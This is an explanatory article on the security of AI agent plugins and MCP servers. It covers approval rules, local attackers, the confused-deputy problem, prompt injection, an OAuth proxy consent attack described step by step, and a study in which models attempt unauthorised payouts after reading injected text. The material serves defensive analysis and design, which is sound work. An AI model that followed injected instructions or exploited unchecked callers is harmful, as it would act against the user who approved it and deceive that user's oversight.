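# AI agent plugins on shared or compromised computers: who can use their pre-approved capabilities

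## What is an agent plugin, and what does it mean to approve its capabilities in advance?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. This program, called the host application, may be a desktop app, a command-line tool or a code editor. The model itself only produces text, so it can act on a computer only through the tools the host application offers it. An agent plugin is an add-on that supplies more tools, such as one that queries a database or one that clicks through pages in a browser where the user is already logged in.

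Some of these actions can do damage, so host applications usually prompt the user before running one. Answering the same prompt repeatedly is tedious, so most products let the user approve an action once for future use. The action then becomes a pre-approved capability, which the plugin may use without another prompt. This may add little risk on a computer that runs only trusted software, but people share computers, and programs on them are sometimes hostile. The question is therefore who else can use an approval that one user gave to one agent.

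### What a plugin contains

Many plugins use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's developer kits, a fourfold rise within the year. A program that offers tools through the protocol is called an MCP server. Despite the name, it often runs on the user's own computer.

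The meaning of "plugin" varies by product. Anthropic defines a plugin for Claude Code, its coding agent, as a directory of components that the host application installs as a unit. The directory may hold written instructions that the model loads when they are relevant, definitions of helper agents, MCP servers, and hooks. A hook is a command that the host application runs automatically at a set event, such as after every file edit, and the model does not control whether it runs. In Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), extensions can supply tools to the agent alongside MCP servers. Browser extensions can also supply tools to an agent inside a browser, where they work with the sites the user has logged in to.

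An enabled Claude Code plugin is part of every session, even when the user doesn't need it. The host application runs the plugin's MCP servers alongside each session and triggers its hooks when their events occur. Anthropic says of the plugin's permissions that "what the plugin runs, it runs as you."

### Accounts, processes and sessions

To an operating system, a program runs "as you" when it runs under your user account, the identity to which the system attaches permissions, such as which files it may open and which settings it may change. Each running copy of a program is called a process, and every process runs under some account. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks that account's permissions. On an ordinary desktop computer, it does not check whether the person at the keyboard wanted the file opened, and it usually does not distinguish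 between two programs run by the same user unless a sandbox puts tighter limits on one of them. A process can also start child processes, which normally run under the same account.

Logon sessions and agent sessions are easy to confuse. A logon session is the operating system's record of one login by one account. The same person can have two at once, one at the desk and one over a remote connection. An agent session is one conversation or task, with its own history and approvals. A single logon session can contain many agent sessions.

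The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, and every request now has to carry its own context, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). One server process may receive interleaved requests from several conversations, and the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of the base protocol forbids servers to treat an open connection or a process as representing a conversation. If a user approves an action "for this session", the host application has to keep track of what that means, because the server cannot determine it from the connection.

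### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user has installed a plugin with an MCP server for a company database and asks the agent why last night's orders failed.

1. The host application sends the request to the model, together with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model returns the name of the database tool and a set of arguments, in this case a query for the failed orders.
3. The host application compares this proposed call with its stored permission rules. If a rule allows the call, it goes ahead without a prompt. If no rule settles the matter, the user usually sees a prompt.
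4. A client, the part of the host application that handles the connection to one server, sends the call to the database server as a message.
5. The server process runs the query. Whenever it opens a file or a network connection on the way, the operating system applies the permissions of the account it runs under.
6. The server returns the rows it found, and the host application passes them to the model, which may propose another call.

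The host application checks the user's consent in step 3. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorisation decisions, while servers keep to their own narrow functions. In Claude Code, too, the application, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Anthropic notes that instructions in a prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the application allows.

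The message in step 4 contains the tool's name, the arguments, the protocol version and the features the client supports. It usually also contains the client's name and version, but the sender fills these in and the Model Context Protocol does not verify them, so the protocol's guidance is not to rely on them for security decisions. No required field shows that a user approved the call, so the database server cannot determine from the message alone whether step 3 took place.

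### How the parts reach each other

Messages need a channel between two processes, and the choice of channel largely settles which other programs could use it.

The simplest way for the client and server to communicate is stdio, short for standard input and output, the streams a process uses to receive and send text. In the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches the server as a child process, writes one message per line to its input, and reads replies from its output. To shut the server down, the client closes the input stream. These streams have no address, so an unrelated program cannot simply connect to them.

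Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server is an independent process that can handle many clients, and each message is a web request to a single address. For a server on the user's own computer, that address is normally a loopback address (127.0.0.1 or localhost), which programs on the same computer use to reach each other, plus a port number that identifies the server. The traffic never leaves the machine, but any local program can try to connect to the port. The specification requires servers to check the header that identifies the website a browser request came from, which guards against DNS rebinding, a trick that lets a remote website use a visitor's browser to talk to local servers. It recommends, but does not require, listening only on loopback and authenticating the client, so a server can skip authentication and still conform to the standard.

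A Unix domain socket, or socket file, is a communication channel whose address is a file path. File permissions can restrict which accounts may connect to it, and the kernel can report the caller's user and process identity, known as peer credentials. MCP has no standard transport that uses Unix domain sockets, but the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of transports permits custom ones and recommends that they reuse the stdio message format. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that other processes on the machine may be able to reach a local server. To keep malicious processes out, it recommends stdio, or else an authorisation token or a socket with restricted access.

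Browser extensions cannot ordinarily start programs on the computer, so they need another route. Google's *Native messaging* describes the one in Chrome. The local program's installer registers a manifest file, either for one user or for the whole computer, that lists the extensions allowed to use the program. The list cannot contain wildcards. When a listed extension opens a connection, Chrome starts the program as a separate process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. Chrome also tells the program which extension is calling, so the caller's identity comes from the browser rather than the extension.

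### Where an approval is kept

Besides yes and no, a permission prompt usually offers options that differ in how long they last and how much they cover. The table below compares these options, using Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* for VS Code. The VS Code entries are for sessions that run on the Copilot agent software, unless noted otherwise.

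| Reach of the approval | Claude Code | VS Code |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A plain "Yes" | "Allow Once" |
| One agent session | Approval of file edits, until the session ends | The "in this Session" options |
| One project | Standing approval of a shell command, in a settings file kept with the project | Workspace approvals, only in the older "Local" sessions, which Microsoft will remove in February 2027 |
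| One user | Rules in the user's own settings file, for every project on the computer | "Always Allow", which survives a restart |
| An administrator's machines | Managed settings, which users cannot override | Policies that block permission levels or force manual approval of certain tools |

Similar-looking approvals can therefore apply in different places. If a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, the approval normally covers future sessions anywhere in that code repository. "Always Allow" in VS Code covers future sessions in any project on the same machine. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is closer to VS Code. According to OpenAI, when a user adds a command to the allow list, Codex writes it to a rules file in the user's home directory and skips the prompt in later runs. Administrators can also impose restrictive rules, and the requirements they set in OpenAI's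 cloud service apply to Codex's command-line tool, app and editor extension.

An approval can also apply more widely than the prompt suggests. Claude Code's terminal version, desktop app and editor extensions all read the same settings files, so a rule saved in one applies in the others. According to Anthropic, Claude Code merges the allow rules from all these files. A matching allow rule in any file therefore permits an action unless another matching rule denies it or requires a prompt. The user may not have written all of these rules, since a team can commit a settings file to a shared repository. Everyone who clones the repository gets the same permissions once they have marked the folder as trusted. Changes to permissions take effect even in a session that is already running.

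Users can approve many actions at once. In VS Code, they can trust every tool from an MCP server or extension with a single checkbox, or choose "Allow all", which runs every tool call in the session without confirmation. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, which Anthropic advises using only in isolated environments such as containers. Both products also have an in-between setting in which a second model reviews each action in place of the user. Microsoft warns that this model can make mistakes.

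### What the stored rule leaves out

In Claude Code, a rule contains a tool's name and, optionally, a specifier such as a command, a file path or a web domain. For an MCP tool, it contains the server's name and the tool's name. VS Code saves a command or the start of one, a web host, or a file or folder. According to OpenAI, a Codex rule pairs a command pattern with a decision to allow, prompt or forbid. All of these rules describe the action, and none specifies the caller, which is the program or person whose request makes the plugin act.

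Approval rules also describe actions imprecisely. Claude Code matches its shell command rules against the text of the command, so a rule meant to block a program can miss it when the model invokes it in another form. Microsoft calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and points users to sandboxing instead.

Rules that identify the caller are rarer. For example, Chrome's native messaging manifest lists the extensions that may connect, but it doesn't limit what they may request. Some MCP servers pass requests to an outside service under a single shared identity. The Model Context Protocol requires these servers to keep a record of which clients each user has approved.

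An approval rule can reasonably leave out the caller as long as every request starts with the user and passes through the host application. If a hostile program can get a request into the host application, the rule matches that request regardless of who sent it. If the program can reach the plugin's port directly, it bypasses the host application's rules. Either way, the plugin may become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority for a caller who lacks it.

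### What a threat model states

Whether a design is safe depends on the threat model, a statement of what the design should protect, from whom, and under which assumptions. One threat model for the database plugin might be to protect the order records from people with other accounts on the same computer, assuming that the kernel enforces permissions correctly and the administrator is honest. Under this model, a stdio server protects the records well, but a loopback server without authentication protects them poorly because a program running under any account can try to connect to its port.

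The verdicts change if the attacker is instead a hostile program running under the user's own account. A socket file that admits only the user's account is a good defence against other people on the machine, but it also admits this program. The program may also be able to read the database password from the plugin's configuration file and query the orders directly. If so, the plugin gives it little added authority, meaning the ability to do things it could not do without the plugin. If the program cannot read the password and the plugin answers anyone who connects, the added authority is access to the whole database.

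## Which attackers should the threat model include, and what can each already do?

Several recent threat models for MCP leave out the other programs on the user's computer. *MCP-ITP* (2026), which studies poisoned tool descriptions that steer an agent, assumes the user and the host application are trustworthy and only the MCP servers are hostile. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), an automated security analysis of MCP tools, assumes an honest server and a remote attacker who can invoke its tools. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers a server that runs on the user's machine and works with Vault, a store for passwords and keys. It lists threats ranging from model errors to hostile tools, but does not include a hostile program on the same machine.

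A check that stops one local attacker may do nothing against another. The five attackers below are listed in order of the access they have before they use the plugin.

### Five attackers

A web page open in the user's browser has the least access. The browser's sandbox prevents the page's code from starting programs or opening files the user hasn't selected, and the same-origin policy prevents it from reading other sites' data. But the page can send network requests, and a server on a loopback port may answer them.

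Browsers have begun to restrict this route. According to *Intent to Extend Experiment* on Chromestatus, Chrome's feature tracker, Chrome 142 introduced a permission prompt for requests from public websites to loopback addresses. Visualware, a vendor of connection-testing software, reports that Chrome 147 extended the prompt in April 2026 to WebSockets, a type of long-lived connection, and that Firefox and Safari did not enforce the restrictions at that time. In browsers that do, loopback has its own permission, and only pages in a secure context (in practice, mostly encrypted ones) can obtain it, according to Mozilla's *Local network access*. The prompt does not protect a user who clicks "Allow". Agents in the cloud have had the same weakness. Until a fix in March 2026, web content in some sessions of the AI code editor Cursor could reach an unauthenticated agent endpoint and run code, according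 to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61613*.

A page can also influence the plugin without connecting to any port. If the agent reads the page, instructions in the text may change what the model does. This attack is called prompt injection. The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, treats a page's influence on AI output as expected behaviour, but possibly as a security issue if the injected text leads to unintended actions or leaks information.

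An attacker with another ordinary user account on the machine can run any program under that account. The attacker may be a colleague, relative or guest, and doesn't have to be at the keyboard, because fast user switching leaves their programs running in the background and a remote login can do the same. File permissions keep the attacker out of the user's private files but don't apply to loopback ports. Bui, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *Man-in-the-Machine*, tested desktop software on Windows, macOS and Linux against this kind of attacker and found weaknesses in 13 products, including six password managers. One of these, RoboForm, exchanged passwords with its browser extension over loopback without authentication, so a program in another account could pose as the extension and read the whole vault. The tested versions are now old, but an MCP server that listens on loopback without authentication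 has the same weakness.

A restricted program, such as a sandboxed app or browser extension, runs under the user's own account with some of that account's permissions removed. A browser extension can use only the sites and browser functions the user has granted it. Some sandboxes remove few permissions. Microsoft describes one Windows technique that removes a process's administrator rights but still runs it as the user, so it can read and write the user's files and other processes. In a threat model, such a process is closer to an unrestricted program.

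Any ordinary program that you download and start runs unrestricted under your account. In Chromium's words, an attacker's code running this way "can do anything you can do". It can read your documents, edit configuration files and replace programs installed only for your account. On Windows, it can usually also load its own code into your other running programs, as Microsoft's *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* explains. It may also be able to install a browser extension, and Chromium's *Security FAQ* places such installations by outside software beyond the browser's threat model. Such a program can also target AI agents, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that "Modify AI Agent Configuration" is already a listed adversary technique.

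An administrator can do all this to every account on the machine, and can also turn off its security features. Microsoft counts administrators as part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that all the other protections depend on.

On many Windows computers, an unrestricted program can easily gain administrator rights. User Account Control (UAC), the Windows feature that prompts the user before a program gains those rights, was meant to prevent this. Google Project Zero, a team of security researchers, says it failed because the limited user and the administrator were the same account with different privileges, so they shared files and settings. A public tool lists 81 techniques for getting past UAC, and some still work on the latest version of Windows 11. Microsoft designed a replacement, Administrator Protection, that runs programs with administrator rights under a separate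 hidden account. Project Zero found nine ways around it, all of which Microsoft fixed, but by December 2025 Microsoft had disabled the feature because of a compatibility problem.

### Added authority

A plugin's added authority is the set of operations an attacker can trigger through the plugin but could not perform without it. If the attacker could already perform all of those operations, the added authority is empty, however badly the plugin checks its callers. Analysts who score software vulnerabilities make the same comparison when they weigh an attacker's privileges before and after an attack.

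The threat model has to define each operation by both the action and the identity that performs it. A second account on the machine can already run commands as itself, but running the same command as the user is a different operation because the operating system checks the user's permissions instead.

*T* also depends on the attacker's route. An attacker who gets a request into the host application can trigger the pre-approved capabilities, but any other capability should prompt for approval. An attacker who connects directly to an MCP server bypasses the host's approval checks and may reach all of the server's tools. If the server authenticates callers and rejects the attacker, *T* is empty for that route.

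The example plugin can read files, run commands, use the user's logged-in browser and call a cloud account. It runs under the user's account without a sandbox and carries out requests from any caller. The user unlocked the cloud login when the plugin started, and the plugin keeps it only in memory. The table shows what authority each attacker would gain from the plugin.

| Attacker | Read files | Run commands | Use the logged-in browser | Call the cloud account |
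|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | All the user's files | Any command, as the user | The user's accounts on other sites | Everything the login permits |
| Another ordinary account | The user's private files | Commands as the user, not only as itself | The user's accounts on all sites | Everything the login permits |
| Restricted program | Files outside its sandbox | Commands outside its sandbox | Sites it has no permission to use | Everything the login permits |
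| Unrestricted program | None | None | None if it can take over the browser, otherwise the user's accounts | None if it can extract the login, otherwise everything the login permits |
| Administrator | None | None | None, since it can take over the browser | None, since it can read the plugin's memory |

Running commands is the most dangerous of the four capabilities because an attacker can use it to get the others. A web page, another account or a restricted program that can make the plugin run any command effectively gains the access of an unrestricted program run by the user. It can then read the user's files without the plugin's file tool, and may be able to take the cloud login from memory. A plugin that only reads files in one folder gives these attackers far less access.

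People increasingly use plugins that can act as well as read. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. In that analysis, "action" tools, which change something outside the model, rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

### The argument that the attacker has already won

Developers often decline to treat attacks by local programs as security flaws, arguing that a hostile program running as the user can already do anything the user can. The Chromium project argues that such a program can modify executables, change configuration files and read any data the account owns, so no application can offer "a serious guarantee of defense" against it. A check inside the application would not help much, since the attacker could remove it by altering the application.

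Raymond Chen, a Microsoft engineer, has applied this reasoning to vulnerability reports for years. Microsoft's *Reporting on what you could do once you get to the other side* discusses a report that a program would load a malicious library if someone planted it in a Windows system folder. Only administrators can write to that folder, so the attacker would go "from administrator to… administrator". A similar Microsoft post (2026) compares such reports to a film in which the heroes sneak in and switch off the enemy's shields. Chen argues that the flaw lies in whatever should have protected the switch. Another Microsoft post considers victims who will run any program the attacker gives them. That attacker can already execute code and doesn't need a clever way to launch commands. For an agent plugin, this case corresponds to the empty "run commands" cell in the unrestricted program's row.

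The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* takes the same position on stdio and states that the project's developer kit does not protect the client or the server from "a malicious counterpart across the stdio channel". Because the client launches the server, a hostile server can already run code on the machine, and a hostile client already controls the server process. If one side can only crash or hang the other, the project treats the problem as an ordinary bug. A flaw stays in scope, however, if an attacker can also reach the affected code over a remote transport, or if it lets a program escape a sandbox. Anyone who runs a stdio server with reduced privileges has to enforce that separation themselves, because the transport "is not a sandbox".

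This policy covers the client and the server it launched. It doesn't address whether the client should act on a third program's requests, or whether a server on a loopback port should answer unknown callers. Developers who cite the policy to dismiss those problems are applying it too broadly.

Windows draws its lines in a way that supports the argument for some attackers and undermines it for others. Microsoft publishes a list of security boundaries, the separations between areas of different trust that it intends to repair when someone finds a serious way through. Under the user boundary, one person "cannot access or tamper with" someone else's code and data unless authorised to. The session boundary applies the same rule to logon sessions: one "cannot access or tamper with another user logon session" without authorisation. There is also a process boundary, meant to keep "an unauthorized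 user mode process" from reading or altering what belongs to other processes. (User mode is the level at which ordinary applications run, outside the kernel.)

In practice, the process boundary gives a plugin only limited protection from other programs that belong to the same user. *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* explains that an application the user launches can load and run code inside another process at the same or a lower privilege level. This is consistent with Windows having a real process boundary if Windows counts such an application as authorised, which is the most natural reading. Most of the user's own programs would then already be allowed to cross that boundary.

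Microsoft's list also includes a boundary around websites in its Edge browser and another around apps in AppContainer, a Windows sandbox. So the argument fails for web pages, other ordinary accounts and properly restricted programs. None of these runs with the user's full authority, and the operating system or browser is supposed to enforce that limit. A plugin that acts for them lets them bypass it.

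People who argue that a local attacker has already won largely accept that this isn't true of every local attacker. Chromium advises people who share a computer to use separate accounts, which would be pointless if it were. It may also treat a Chrome component as vulnerable if someone can use it to gain higher privileges on the machine. Microsoft's older article *The Case of the Insecure Security Software* calls such local flaws unimportant on a computer whose only user is an administrator. On family computers with unprivileged accounts, on kiosks and on servers with many remote users, the same flaws break the separation between users. A plugin developer usually cannot know which kind of computer the plugin will run on.

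### What a plugin may hold that the attacking program lacks

An unrestricted program is a harder case. It can already read the user's files and run commands as the user, so a check in the plugin would not prevent either. The Nx malware of August 2025, for example, used AI tools on its victims' machines to search for files that it could have found itself. But an account on the computer is only one source of a plugin's authority, and the program may not be able to use three others.

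A plugin can hold a credential for a remote server that the user's local account cannot access by itself. A Vault plugin, for example, holds a token that lets whoever can use it read secrets on that server. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines attackers who never obtain the credential. After a legitimate user authorises an MCP server, an attacker sends it further tool calls. If the server does not distinguish between its callers, it may run the attacker's calls under the user's authorisation. The paper's attacker is remote, but a local program that can reach the server could do the same.

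Another is a logged-in session. A user may have logged in to a bank or email account with a password and a code from a phone. A program that arrives later has neither, but a plugin that controls the browser can act in the account while the login lasts. An attacker could instead copy the browser's stored login data, although browser makers have made this harder, for instance by tying its encryption to one program.

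The operating system may also grant permissions to individual programs. Controlled Folder Access in Windows is meant to keep potentially malicious apps from changing selected folders. If the user has exempted the agent's tools, a hostile program could use the plugin to make changes it could not make directly. However, the protection is already weak, and Microsoft classes the feature as defence in depth and does not, by default, issue security updates for ways around it.

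Defenders of the "already won" argument can answer much of this well. If the program can load code into the plugin, it can take the token from memory and call the remote service itself. If it can control the browser, it can use the user's accounts without the plugin. It could also wait for the user to type a password. Over enough time, *P* may grow to include almost everything in *T*.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "already" means. Chromium counts whatever the program could eventually obtain, which is sensible when deciding what an application can guarantee. A plugin developer also has reason to count what the program can do today, without further attacks. Reading another process's memory takes some skill, may trigger security software, and may be impossible on a system that separates programs more strictly. Sending a request to a plugin that answers any caller is much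 easier. A check on callers won't stop a determined attacker who controls the whole account, but it blocks this easier attack.

Browser developers already accept measures of this kind. Edge encrypts saved passwords even though Microsoft describes the encryption as mainly "a deterrent to attackers" and not a hard boundary. Bui and colleagues found other developers less consistent. They often quoted experts who consider defence against local attackers futile, then added some authentication or encryption anyway, rarely with the care they would have taken on a network. None of the password managers in the study had cryptographic protection good enough to keep the attacker out completely. The attacker in those tests used another user's account and had not compromised the victim's, so the developers were misapplying an argument about fully compromised accounts.

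A plugin can also hide who acted. If a hostile program deletes a cloud server by calling the plugin, the cloud provider sees a valid login from the user's usual computer, through software the user installed. On the computer itself, the deletion comes from a process that belongs to the agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes a working agent as a tree of processes, with the host application at the top and its MCP servers, shells and browsers below. Security software that flags an unknown program for opening a shell may ignore a shell opened inside this tree. The Model Context Protocol warns of a similar problem. When a server passes on tokens issued for another service, the logs may name the wrong source, which makes it harder for investigators to establish what happened.

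An attacker who already has the cloud login can delete the server with or without the plugin, so the plugin gives them no added authority. But acting through the plugin can disguise the attacker, and the user may then have to explain an action that the records attribute to them. This separate harm is a reason to record the caller of each request, even where blocking the caller would achieve little.

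An administrator who controls the kernel can read the plugin's memory, replace its checks and edit its logs, so no defence that depends on the machine can be relied on. The remote service can still limit what the plugin's credentials allow. HashiCorp advises against giving the Vault server a root or shared token, and recommends a token that the user creates with limited permissions. It also offers a setting that disables the tools for creating, editing and removing secrets, but an administrator, or an unrestricted program that can edit the configuration, could turn those tools back on. The token's limits would remain in place because Vault enforces them on its own server.

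## How does a plugin become a confused deputy for another program?

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described the accident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), and he calls his account "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

### The overwritten billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a system directory called SYSX.

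1. Any user could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so the compiler wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
3. SYSX also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of that file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.
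4. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested permission to write. The operating system found the licence and opened the file.
5. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It also could not refuse to write to SYSX, since someone with legitimate access might want output there. Blocking only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

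The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence, and nobody could have noticed without checking every place where the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, a plugin tool that opens any file whose name it receives may be harmless until someone gives the plugin broader access, even if the tool's code stays the same.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, with no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose between the two. Under the user's authority, the compiler's request to open the billing file would have failed. But some applications soon needed to choose among more than two sources, and programs also had kinds of authority that did not involve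 files.

### A definition that fits plugins

*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) reduces Hardy's case to four conditions. A privilege is a pair (*o*, *r*) of an operation *o* and a resource *r*, such as writing to the billing file. The caller *U* has the set of privileges Priv(*U*), and the deputy *D* has the set Priv(*D*).

| Condition | The compiler | A database plugin |
|---|---|---|
| (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*) | The user may not write to the billing file | A program in another account may not read the order records |
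| (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*) | The compiler may, because of its licence | The plugin may, because it holds the database password |
| *U* sends *D* a request | The user names the billing file as the output file | The program connects to the plugin and requests a query |
| *D* performs (*o*, *r*) as a consequence | The compiler overwrites the file | The plugin runs the query and returns the records |

Under the first condition, whether a plugin is a confused deputy depends on which program is attacking. If a program can already read the database password, it has the privilege itself, so the plugin isn't a confused deputy for that program, even though it may be careless to let the plugin answer.

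Read literally, the four conditions cover too much. They include the compiler's write to the statistics file, which the user could not write to directly but triggered by running the compiler. Gallo therefore also asks whether the request specified the target and whether the requester was entitled to cause the action, even if only through someone else. The user's request did not specify the statistics file, so writing to it was the compiler's own housekeeping. A customer who pays through a payment gateway has no direct access to the banking system but is entitled to cause the payment, so that is ordinary delegation. In the billing case, the user specified the target and had no right to cause the write.

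To apply the second test, a plugin needs a record of who may cause each action. Stored approval rules usually omit the caller, so the plugin has no record to check an unknown program against.

### Two kinds of confusion

A plugin can act for the wrong party in two ways. In the first, another program sends it a tool call, and the plugin handles the call as if the user's host application had sent it. In the second, called prompt injection, the right host application sends the call, but the model proposed it because of text it had read.

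People use "confused deputy" for both. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example of the second. A user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent passes this request, but not the task's read-only limit, to a second agent that handles finance. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request. Authenticating the caller correctly doesn't prevent this, because the payment service receives no information that a stranger's email prompted the call.

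*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of attack as one in which the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The definition depends on context, so the same instruction to delete a file may be legitimate if the user typed it and an attack if it came from somebody else's document. A defence therefore has to work out which input led to the action and where that input came from. The paper describes ideal functions that would supply these answers, but a real defence has to infer the answers from the behaviour of a neural network.

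The first confusion is easier to look for, because the check is missing from ordinary code. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* analyses 6,137 MCP servers. The researchers traced each tool from the incoming call to the operation it performed, and looked for a check that authorised that particular call. When the code was unclear, they made test calls. They found that 2,846 servers (46.4%) either had no authorisation or reused an earlier authorisation without checking who was calling. Among servers for software developers, the share was 52%. They also examined 87 popular open-source projects separately, and found that eight had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

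The 46.4% figure describes the servers' code and is a weaker guide to how many servers an attacker could reach. Unrelated programs may be unable to reach a stdio server even if it has no authorisation. A later section covers servers that listen on local ports, which unrelated programs may be able to reach.

Defences against prompt injection do little to stop a plugin from accepting calls from the wrong program. They work on what the model reads or proposes, for example by filtering untrusted text or having a second model review each action. A program that connects directly to the plugin sends tool calls without going through a model, so these defences never examine them.

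If the program instead submits its request through the host application, the defences run, but the request may arrive through the same channel as the user's instructions. A filter that treats only documents as untrusted would then let the request through. The model is also unlikely to challenge it. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

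A plugin that authenticates its callers perfectly will still carry out an injected instruction, because the call comes from the user's own host application.

### Checking the call but not the caller

If a model can't reliably tell instructions from other text, ordinary code can still check the call it proposes. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examined whether common agent software does this by default. It covered LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

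The study distinguishes two controls. Capability gating determines which tools the model can call. Per-call authorisation determines whether a particular call, with its actual amounts and account numbers, may go ahead. Mellafe Zuvic read specific versions of the three products' public source code, looking for per-call authorisation that was on by default and would block the call if the check failed. All three products had capability gating, but none had per-call authorisation by default.

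LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the values the model supplied. They may check that those values have the right form, but that check would not catch a correctly formatted account number that belongs to a thief. Stripe's toolkit also limits which actions are available and what its access key can do. Within those limits, the public code passes on the amount, customer and other payment details the model chose. Developers who want a human approval step in these systems have to add it themselves.

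To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a simulated merchant system and supplied a fixed model output that redirected payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal process changed the account. The same call failed when it went through ScopeGate, a control that Mellafe Zuvic wrote for the study. ScopeGate checks that:

- the operator's policy covers the tool;
- restricted values, such as account numbers, are on an approved list;
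- any payment is within a set limit;
- the call carries a key that guards against repeats, where the policy requires one.

It refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error. The operator writes the policy, and the model must have no way to change it.

| Test of ScopeGate | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared unauthorised calls | None allowed |
| 40 rounds against an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal | 29 unauthorised attempts, none allowed |
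| 10 legitimate calls | None refused |
| 10 trials with a payment agent based on the model Latam-GPT | 10 unauthorised payouts attempted, all refused |

In the remaining 11 rounds against the attacking model, nine calls were malformed and two were harmless. The prepared calls also exposed a bug in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a number.

A companion test of 27 models measured how often they attempted an unauthorised call after reading injected text that presented the call as part of the user's task. The average rate was 60.3% for the 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for the 15 flagship models, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. The test counted attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts, and the models predate the current generation.

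The finding about defaults is the strongest part of the study, since anyone can check it against the public code. However, it concerns software for building agents, while finished host applications such as Claude Code do compare each proposed call with stored rules. The evidence for ScopeGate is weaker, because the person who built it also designed the tests, and they included only ten legitimate calls. A control that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still let all ten through about 6% of the time.

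The study's attacker controls content but not code, so its threat model excludes hostile local programs. ScopeGate's published procedure has no step that identifies the caller. If a hostile local program could send calls through ScopeGate with a valid key, the checks on values would limit the damage by blocking payments to unknown accounts, but the program could still make any payment the policy permits. If it could reach the payment tool directly, it would bypass ScopeGate.

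### A consent that covers the wrong client

The MCP documentation includes a confused-deputy case that is a clear example of the first confusion. It involves OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account at another service without sharing the password. The program requesting access is called the client.

An MCP proxy server connects many clients to one outside service. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, an attack is possible when four conditions are all met: the proxy uses one fixed client identity with the outside service for all clients; it lets new clients register automatically; the outside service remembers the user's consent in a browser cookie; and the proxy does not obtain consent for each client before sending the user to the outside service.

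1. The user connects a legitimate client through the proxy and approves access on the outside service's consent screen. The service stores a cookie recording that this user approved the proxy.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives an address of their own for the reply, and sends the user a link that starts a login.
3. If the user follows the link, the browser presents the cookie. The outside service recognises the proxy's identity and skips the consent screen.
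4. The outside service returns an authorisation code to the proxy. The proxy then issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
5. The attacker exchanges this code for an access token and can use the outside service through the proxy as the user.

The outside service acted correctly according to its records, because the user had approved the proxy. But the user had never approved the attacker's client. The service could not tell the two clients apart because both used the proxy's identity. The proxy could have told them apart, but it did not check whether the user had approved the client making the request.

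The fix is for the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the browser to the outside service. If the client is new, the proxy shows its own consent page, even if the user has already approved other clients. The page gives the client's name, the access it wants and the address that will receive the tokens. The check has to come first because the outside service may skip its own consent page when it finds the old cookie. The proxy must also check that the reply address exactly matches the registered one, so that an attacker cannot use an approved client's identity with a different address.

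The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires proxies that have a fixed identity and accept automatic registration to get consent for each client. The July 2026 revision deprecated automatic registration, but proxies that support it can still have the confused deputy flaw.

Consent for each client is only as reliable as the identification of that client, which is difficult on a shared computer. A desktop program often receives its reply at a localhost address, which does not show which program is listening. Under another registration method, clients identify themselves with a document published on the web. The specification states that these documents "cannot prevent `localhost` URL impersonation by themselves". It recommends extra warnings and permits, but does not require, stronger proof of identity.

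MCP servers must also reject tokens not issued for them and not forward a client's token to another service. These rules prevent a token for one service from working at another, but they do not establish who is presenting the token, because a bearer token works for anyone who has it.

### Handing over the permission with the request

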